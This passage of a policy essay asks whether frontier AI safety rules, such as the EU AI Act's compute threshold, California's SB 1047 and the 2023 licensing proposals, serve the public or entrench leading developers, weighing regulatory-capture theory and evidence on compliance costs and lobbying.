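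AI development fits this model only loosely, since several large developers compete at the frontier. A bigger problem is that many of the proposed duties are fixed costs. A safety plan or an annual audit costs about the same whether a model answers a million questions or a billion. It doesn't change the cost of one more answer, so ΔMC is zero and the dominant company only loses money. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which the formula covers.

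A fixed cost can still help the leader by driving competitors out or keeping them from starting, a possibility Salop and Scheffman mention. A critic who thinks audits and safety plans protect the leading developers should therefore look for companies that quit, merged or never trained a large model because of these requirements. The formula could, however, apply to duties to monitor customers for misuse, because checking each conversation adds a small cost every time.

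### Bootleggers and Baptists

Neither account explains why the public would go along with a rule that serves a few companies. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offered an answer drawn partly from his work in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach the regulators economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that people in the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them.

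Yandle's title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell alcohol illegally when the legal sellers are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law. Regulators are content too, because Yandle thought they generally preferred simple, uniform rules, which leave fewer decisions to get wrong, are easier to enforce and look fair. A compute threshold has the same attractions for an agency, whether or not it measures danger well.

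Yandle also mentions the thirteenth-century London weavers, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to have the dimensions of London cloth. A frontier developer that asks the law to require its own testing methods is in much the same position. The comparison is imperfect because an untested model might hurt people, unlike cloth of a different width.

In the AI dispute, one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely worried about its models and better placed than its competitors to meet the rules it asks for. Yandle's theory does not separate the two motives when one company has both. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

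### What would prove capture

Under all three accounts, it is easy to suspect someone of influencing a rule for their own gain, since nearly every rule helps somebody. Stigler thought analysts should infer a law's purpose from its effects. He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railroads. He found stricter limits where railroads carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

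The pattern fits railroads using state law against a competitor, but it does not show what the railroads did. Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds if they served only one, a difference that road damage can hardly explain.

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars have diagnosed capture far too readily from results alone. One of their examples resembles the charge against frontier developers. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, and inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American regulation, or broad public support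 could also explain why the rule stayed in place.

They are just as wary of treating a striking quotation as proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railroads. He expected the new commission to adopt the railroads' view and shield them from harsher legislation. Writers have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. Clark's remark that a crisis would give policymakers "air cover" is even weaker evidence, because he was not describing any benefit to his company.

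Carpenter and Moss would require three things of anyone who claims capture. The critic should define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, there should be evidence that the industry acted with this aim and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move, because showing that it had a motive or benefited is not enough.

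*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that its proponents doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. They suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find proof of intent hard to find. They also accept that their standard will miss some real cases, so a company's conduct is not shown to be innocent just because the charge fails this test.

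To meet the test for an AI threshold, critics would have to say where a disinterested legislature would have set it, which is hard when specialists disagree about what the threshold should measure. They would also need drafts, amendments or internal messages showing that a developer moved it. The public record usually contains only the developer's proposal and the final text.

Even proof of capture might not justify abolishing a rule. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where special interests make a rule less useful to the public than it could be, from strong capture, where the rule does net harm. They think most or all regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and suspect that strong capture is much rarer. A weakly captured threshold should be fixed rather than abolished.

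Carpenter and Moss add that companies can capture policy by weakening rules, which they call corrosive capture. They consider it the more common worry of recent decades and list federal preemption of state regulation among its tools. Developers and investors who want the federal government to override state AI laws can therefore face the same accusation as those who ask for new laws, and a critic would have to meet the same standard of proof.

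### What a fixed cost does to different companies

Suppose that complying with a frontier AI law costs $20 million a year, regardless of a company's size, and that the law exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million, the threshold in SB 53. The $20 million figure is invented, and complying with a law that only requires developers to publish documents might cost much less. For comparison, the table also shows a penalty set at 1 per cent of revenue.

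| Annual revenue | Fixed cost of $20 million as a share of revenue | Penalty of 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | exempt | exempt |
| $600 million | 3.3% | $6 million |
| $2 billion | 1% | $20 million |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | $500 million |

Young companies with little revenue pay nothing under such a threshold, so the claim that it crushes start-ups is wrong if it refers to them. The claim is much stronger for a company that has just outgrown the exemption. As a share of revenue, the cost to the $600 million company is about 83 times the cost to the $50 billion company.

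The sudden cost at the threshold also gives a growing company a reason to stay small. A company that keeps 20 per cent of its revenue as profit earns nearly $100 million just below the $500 million line. Once it crosses the line it pays the $20 million, and its revenue has to reach $600 million before its profit is back to $100 million. A legislature could weaken this incentive by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion.

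The compliance bill can also be compared with the cost of training. If a single training run costs $1 billion, the bill adds 2 per cent. If a company trains one model at 10^26 FLOP for about $70 million, Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost, the bill adds 29 per cent. So the company most at risk is a mid-sized one that trains a model just large enough for the law to cover, such as a business software firm with revenue of $2 billion and a modest AI team. It could decide to build its products on a frontier developer's model instead, which would give the frontier developer a new customer and remove a competitor.

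Investors may also take later costs into account. A start-up below the $500 million threshold pays nothing today, but its backers hope it will grow past that. This effect is probably small for a company expected to reach $10 billion and larger for one expected to stop at $700 million.

Scaled penalties put more of the burden on large companies, though less than the table suggests. A company pays a penalty only if it breaks the law, so penalties don't even out the yearly cost of obeying it. Scaled penalties do make large companies take the law seriously, since a fine of $6 million would hardly trouble a company with revenue of $50 billion. An annual fee set as a percentage of revenue would spread the cost of supervision more evenly.

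Liability, the duty to pay people whom a model harms, tends to grow with the number of users, so it is greatest for the developers with the largest businesses. It can favour small companies, because a developer with too few assets to pay for a disaster may take more risks. Legislators could require insurance to deal with this, but the premium might become another fixed cost. None of these adjustments would help publishers of open-weight models meet duties that require control over a model after its release.

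### Measured effects in other industries

Evidence that regulation burdens small companies more than large ones goes back decades. Carpenter and Moss describe 1987 work by the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, an effect they called predation. Carpenter and Moss accept that rules can have unequal effects but object to inferring a purpose from those effects. Conversable Economist gives two more examples from Peltzman. Large drug companies bear the cost of federal approval far more easily than small innovators do, and the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 led many small banks to close or sell. The number of banks that disappeared does not by itself show how many would have done so without the rules.

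The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer parallel in technology. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 per cent for visitors in the EU. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors.

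*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave and that the entry of new ones fell by half. The fixed-cost argument needs this kind of evidence, which covers products that never appeared.

Both findings support the general worry, but they apply poorly to frontier AI. The GDPR covers small companies, while a law with a $500 million exemption leaves most of them alone. A modest legal burden may also be enough to end an app that cost little to make, but not a model that took $70 million of computing to train. And websites may drop small vendors to limit their own legal risk, regardless of what the vendors spend on compliance. Something similar could happen in AI if corporate customers came to prefer models from developers with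 familiar safety certificates.

### What experts say about AI lobbying

These effects do not show what AI companies have tried to obtain. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews on that question with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American and came from government, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups; a few were from Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

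They gave each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management, mainly withholding facts about models | 9 |
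| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These counts show the number of interviews in which experts singled out each channel. They do not measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. An expert who has just read a list may also mention a channel that would not otherwise have come to mind.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, the reverse of Sacks's fear. Their examples included attempts to raise the compute threshold in the European AI Act so that it covered fewer models. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One said that developers were not yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because they had not yet commercialized their products. That reason is weaker now, given Anthropic's revenue since then.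 The other doubted that regulatory barriers to entry mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars. That argument holds for the largest developers but not for the mid-sized company in the example above.

A former congressional staff member came close to making the accusation, saying that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Other experts thought some companies sincerely put public safety first, or that self-interested firms could exploit the positions of sincere ones. Most did not believe companies had captured American AI policy at the time. The interviews took place more than a year before SB 53 became law, so they cannot establish what developers wanted from later bills.

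Lobbying records show how much lobbying takes place but little about its aims. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of those active that year. In the same year, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These totals do not distinguish lobbyists who want a stricter threshold from those who want none. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, a difference that disclosure forms seldom reveal.

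*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of influence in the press instead. It listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The arguments that appeared most often alongside them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest demands restraint. All three are arguments against regulation, which again points towards corrosive capture. But the paper says it did not try to measure the extent of capture. News articles also favour open conflict, so a quiet change to the wording of a threshold would be easy to miss.

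### What companies put in writing

Outsiders have good reason to scrutinize the information that companies give regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows much more than its regulators. Policymakers who know they lack expertise then ask the dominant companies for help, though those companies have a stake in the answer. One worry is that companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can assess.

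Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked for this in public comments to American federal agencies. They gathered responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information connected with AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When tested on comments the researchers had marked by hand, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their form.

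Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were also not unusual in citing their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and more of them were civil society groups than businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

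That conclusion is reasonable for comments, though citations are an imperfect measure of technical advantage. A developer can describe unpublished tests of its own model to an agency without citing anything, and no university can check the description. The business group also includes companies of every kind, so its results are weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which the associations make the formal case for the companies they represent. This matters when judging a developer's record, because a company can support a rule under its own name while an association it belongs to opposes it. One congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally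 lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

It is also hard to tell whether a comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where agencies referred to public comments, they made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently to build a record that would stand up in court.

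## The 2023 licensing proposals and the European Union's compute threshold

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the United States Senate on 16 May 2023 to license the most capable AI models. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the strongest language model at the time, two months earlier. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape to outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

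Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define the models it would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, provided it could change as algorithms improved, but he preferred to define the models by their abilities. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. He did not want to stop start-ups, individual researchers or open-source projects from working below the threshold, though he accepted that they might need some rules too.

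Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, rather than for the models of the time. GPT-4 would therefore have needed no licence. OpenAI proposed the threshold before reaching it, which somewhat weakens the charge that it wanted to use the threshold against rivals. However, OpenAI was also the company most likely to reach it first and could expect to influence the tests. At the hearing, Altman offered to send the senators a list of dangerous abilities and to recommend people who could run the agency.

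Six days later Altman and two of his co-founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which applied the idea internationally. An authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would stay free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The post also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. Such a limit would hold back OpenAI and give the companies behind it time to catch up, so it fits poorly with a plan to shut them out.

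Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether he worried about concentration in the industry. Altman expected only a few companies to be able to build the most capable models. He saw dangers in that but also benefits, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. He added that consumers needed enough providers to have a real choice. Critics could fairly point out that Altman, who ran the leading company, was comfortable with having few competitors.

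### Amodei's tests for all models

Dario Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the month Anthropic launched Claude 2. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) based his case on six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the hard steps in making a biological weapon that people cannot learn from textbooks or Google. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that in two or three years models might supply all of them unless developers added safeguards.

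Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, and to fund research on measuring what models can do. His most demanding request was for compulsory tests. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House that they would test their models, and he wrote that legislation could go further by "mandating these tests for all models" and requiring models to pass them before deployment. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary.

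Amodei's written testimony contains no exemption for small developers, so on its face his proposal reached much further than Altman's. He also speaks of "new and more powerful models" in the same passage and may have meant only those, but the phrase "all models" gave start-ups reason to worry in 2023.

Amodei's spoken answer on open models, which Tech Policy Press gives in full, was more careful than the written proposal. Senator Richard Blumenthal had raised Meta's Llama models, which anyone could obtain and adapt. Amodei said that open source was good for most sciences, that small and medium-sized open models had a place, and that even the largest released so far carried relatively limited risks. He worried about where the trend would lead, because developers lose control of a model once they release it openly. He wanted advocates of open release to solve this problem and suggested separate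 obligations for large entities that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before releasing it.

Few developers besides Meta fitted that description, and Meta was far richer than Anthropic. The answer therefore shows a company asking for obligations on a rival whose free models threatened the business of selling access, not one trying to crush small challengers.

Also at the hearing, Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with an unnamed company that had given the same job to graduate students, and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he cared more that the tests could change as people learned. Such a rule would have added little to Anthropic's existing work but raised the other company's costs considerably. It might also have been right, since poor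 testers can miss a real danger.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in autumn 2026, traces Anthropic's case for regulation back to this testimony and argues that such rules stifle new companies before they can grow. In July 2023, however, Anthropic was itself a challenger, with fewer customers and a weaker model than OpenAI, and compulsory tests would have delayed its attempt to catch up.

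### Objections from open-model developers and researchers

Disagreement began at the hearing itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, through existing agencies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported safety reviews before wide release but feared what he called technocracy combined with oligarchy, in which a handful of companies would shape what people believe.

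People who built or studied open models objected more strongly. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, compared a licence to train a model with a licence to write code. Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher, argued in a July 2023 essay that licensing would give a few companies and governments the full power of AI and leave everyone else with restricted products. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licences could not keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands for long, because training was getting cheaper. They added that if the whole economy came to depend on two or three licensed models, a single flaw could do damage everywhere at once.

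In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI. David Sacks made a similar charge two years later. LeCun's and Delangue's employers both had an obvious interest in the matter.

These objections are strongest against requiring a licence for every model. Altman had proposed exempting most open models, so his critics had to argue that the exemption would not last. They had a point if the compute threshold stayed fixed. Altman said it would have to change but didn't say whether it should rise as the most advanced models used more compute.

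### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules since the year before. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It classed systems for hiring or grading students, for example, as "high risk", which required documentation, human oversight and assessment before sale. The draft largely ignored models like GPT-3, which have no single use. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed extending the law to general-purpose AI, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by industry associations.

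Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials that June, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it in TIME. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* compares OpenAI's requests with the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. That text was Parliament's negotiating position, and negotiations with the member states changed it considerably before the Act became law in 2024.

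| What OpenAI asked for in September 2022 | What the Act of 2024 provides |
|---|---|
| No treatment of general-purpose systems as high risk by default | A separate chapter for general-purpose models, with its own duties |
| Removal of a clause making systems high risk if their text or images could pass for authentic human work | No such clause; providers and users must disclose or label certain AI content |
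| No new assessment after an update made for safety | No general exemption, but changes planned in the first assessment do not trigger a new one |
| Exemptions for modest uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job adverts | An exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions, unless they profile people |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for", referring to the clause on human-looking content. The sequence does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had lobbied along similar lines. The American government also warned Brussels in October 2022 that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Any of these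 could have persuaded legislators. So could the merits of the changes, since it would be strange to put a chatbot through the same procedure as a system that rejects job applicants merely because the chatbot can write a convincing paragraph.

One draft article exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out in its white paper that this gave companies a reason not to look for misuse. It suggested exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The paper also says that OpenAI already reviewed applications and blocked repeated abuse, which it could do because customers reached GPT-3 through its servers. The suggested exemption would therefore have required almost nothing new of OpenAI. The publisher of an open-weight model would have found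 it harder to qualify because it had no way to monitor its users. The paper does not discuss competitors, so it does not show whether OpenAI intended this.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed to make them the legal minimum. This criticism conflicts with the usual accusation that leading developers use regulation against rivals, because a leader that wants to burden its rivals should welcome laws that require its own practices. In Brussels OpenAI mostly wanted freedom for its existing products, and much of that freedom would also have helped smaller companies.

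Altman sharpened the contrast with his Senate testimony within days, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He then said it had no plans to leave. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had provided the white paper at policymakers' request and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

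Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recall in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's rapid rise in popularity after its November 2022 release surprised European legislators. In response, Parliament's text of June 2023 set duties for the provider of any "foundation model", a powerful model trained on large quantities of data. These included assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category. The duties had no size threshold, so they also applied to Europe's young developers.

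During the autumn, negotiators looked for a way to put heavier duties on only the largest models. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected all binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral, a Paris start-up that was founded that spring and published open-weight models, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. The dispute nearly prevented the Act from passing.

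Under the compromise reached on 9 December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model would have some duties, and providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have more. The Commission said at the time that the higher tier covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini, which Google had announced three days before the deal. Inflection AI, an American start-up, had just reported using about 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2. Mistral's models were well below the threshold, and outside estimates put Claude 2 below it as well.

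The threshold therefore covered the two leaders but not their challengers, the opposite of what the accusation predicts. Much of the pressure for that outcome came from Mistral, one of the challengers, and the governments that backed it. If anyone shaped the threshold for private advantage, Mistral is at least as likely to have done so as OpenAI, although the governments backing Mistral also had a public reason to want their own AI industries. Some members of Parliament felt misled in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which had also invested billions in OpenAI.

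By mid-2025, Epoch AI counted several challengers among the developers above the threshold, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, with Mistral Large 2. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The frontier developers' newer flagships almost certainly exceed the threshold too. Some strong rivals remained below it. The published size and training data of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, imply only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

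### What crossing the line means

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If it designates the model as posing systemic risk, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

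The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its test results, training data and number of users. More than 10,000 registered business users in the EU count as a sign of high impact on the market. The Commission could use this power to designate an efficient model like DeepSeek's, so the Act depends less on compute than it would with the threshold alone, but it is also less predictable for companies near the threshold.

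Providers of all general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. OpenAI says it publishes such summaries for its models. Developers of models above the compute threshold must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) point out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the rules apply to American companies that want to operate in the European market.

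The Act does not require the licence that Altman had proposed. A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, but it must comply with the rules and be ready to show that it has done so. This makes the Act a much weaker barrier to entry than a licensing agency would have been. However, the Act has no revenue exemption like the one in California's SB 53, so a start-up that trains above the threshold takes on the same legal duties as Google. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run costs roughly $7 million in computing, so quite small companies can reach the threshold.

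Below the compute threshold, the publisher of an open-weight model with a free and open licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for other companies, but not the copyright policy or the summary of training content. Above the threshold this exemption does not apply, although the publisher still has no control over copies that people have downloaded. European legislators thus left unsolved part of the problem that Amodei had described to the Senate.

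Companies that adapt somebody else's model fare better. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $9 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Hardly any start-up that fine-tunes a model for its customers would come near that amount, and neither would someone who removes the model's safeguards.

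### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and completed in July 2025, gives the details. Developers may sign the Code or show by other means that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. A developer need not meet the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. The cutoff for this exemption rises as the best open-weight model improves, which gives some help to companies behind the frontier.

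OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, along with smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest, especially the copyright provisions, as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the best-known Chinese publishers of open-weight models, were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

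Meta's refusal could support the critics, since the largest Western publisher of open-weight models rejected a document that the leading closed developers accepted. But Mistral, which also published open weights and had far less money than Meta, signed. Meta could easily have paid for compliance, so its objection looks more like a large company resisting regulation than a small one unable to afford it.

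The duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that other companies can expect more requests for information. Signing can therefore reduce the work for a company with a small legal team.

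Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The fixed sum applies when turnover is below €500 million, so a company with turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15 per cent of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which ought to prevent the worst cases, but the formula still exposes small developers to the largest fines relative to turnover. It is too early to know how the Commission will use these powers.

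### Licences in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

In both capitals, OpenAI wanted strict control of future models with dangerous abilities and light treatment of the products it was selling, so its two campaigns are more consistent than they first appear. The company was open about this in its May 2023 post, which compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. It would have lobbied much the same way whether it sincerely held this view or wanted to look responsible while putting off any restrictions on its own business.

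The dates do not fit the simplest version of the accusation. OpenAI asked for licences before any model, including its own, had reached the level it described, and it had made its requests in Brussels eight months before that. It also had not reversed its position on the same rule, because the high-risk category in the European draft concerned everyday uses and had little to do with pandemics or models that escape control.

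The two American proposals differ in coverage. Altman's would have exempted start-ups and most open models, at least at first, while Amodei's written text would have covered everyone. If anything in the 2023 testimonies supports the critics, it is Amodei's phrase "all models", although Anthropic, as a challenger, would also have borne the cost.

OpenAI was already doing part of what it asked the law to require. Altman told the Senate that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it, and that it had tested for self-replication. Compulsory tests would therefore have added less to OpenAI's costs than to a newcomer's. But an agency could have revoked a licence and stopped OpenAI's main business, and none of the company's voluntary practices carried a comparable risk.

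OpenAI later dropped its demand for licensing. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, to a friendlier audience preoccupied with China, and warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI down, as Fortune (2025) reports. The Washington Post noted that he now thought it would be disastrous to require government approval before release. The reversal suggests that OpenAI was insincere in 2023, or at least not deeply convinced, since models had moved closer to the dangers he had described. It is also evidence against the idea that licences were meant to keep out competitors. DeepSeek and others had narrowed OpenAI's lead by then, so licences would have been more useful for that purpose in 2025 than in 2023.

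## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

By September 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed general safety laws for frontier AI, but Congress had not. The state bills are better evidence of what developers wanted than the 2023 Senate testimony, because each bill went through several drafts and companies had to decide whether to support a specific text.

### California's first attempt

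SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it also covered companies that spent $10 million or more modifying such a model. By Epoch AI's later estimates, nobody had yet trained a model above the compute threshold.

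The bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down, assess its risks and hire outside auditors. It would also have set up a state board to oversee developers and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

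In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed his bill, SB 1047, arguing that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter for federal agencies and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing the safety protocols, but it did not complain about the compute threshold or the cost of compliance.

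Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could revoke a developer's licence, whereas SB 1047 did not require a licence. OpenAI could fairly answer that it had always wanted federal rules, but the federal measures it praised in the letter included voluntary commitments that it said "reinforced our existing practices". The next day, former OpenAI researchers warned Newsom in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that companies racing to build artificial general intelligence might create systems that could launch "unprecedented cyberattacks" or help make biological weapons.

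Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill could make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto. They objected to liability regardless of fault and to "know your customer" rules, under which cloud companies would have to check who was renting large amounts of computing. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups, argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and could change to cover small companies.

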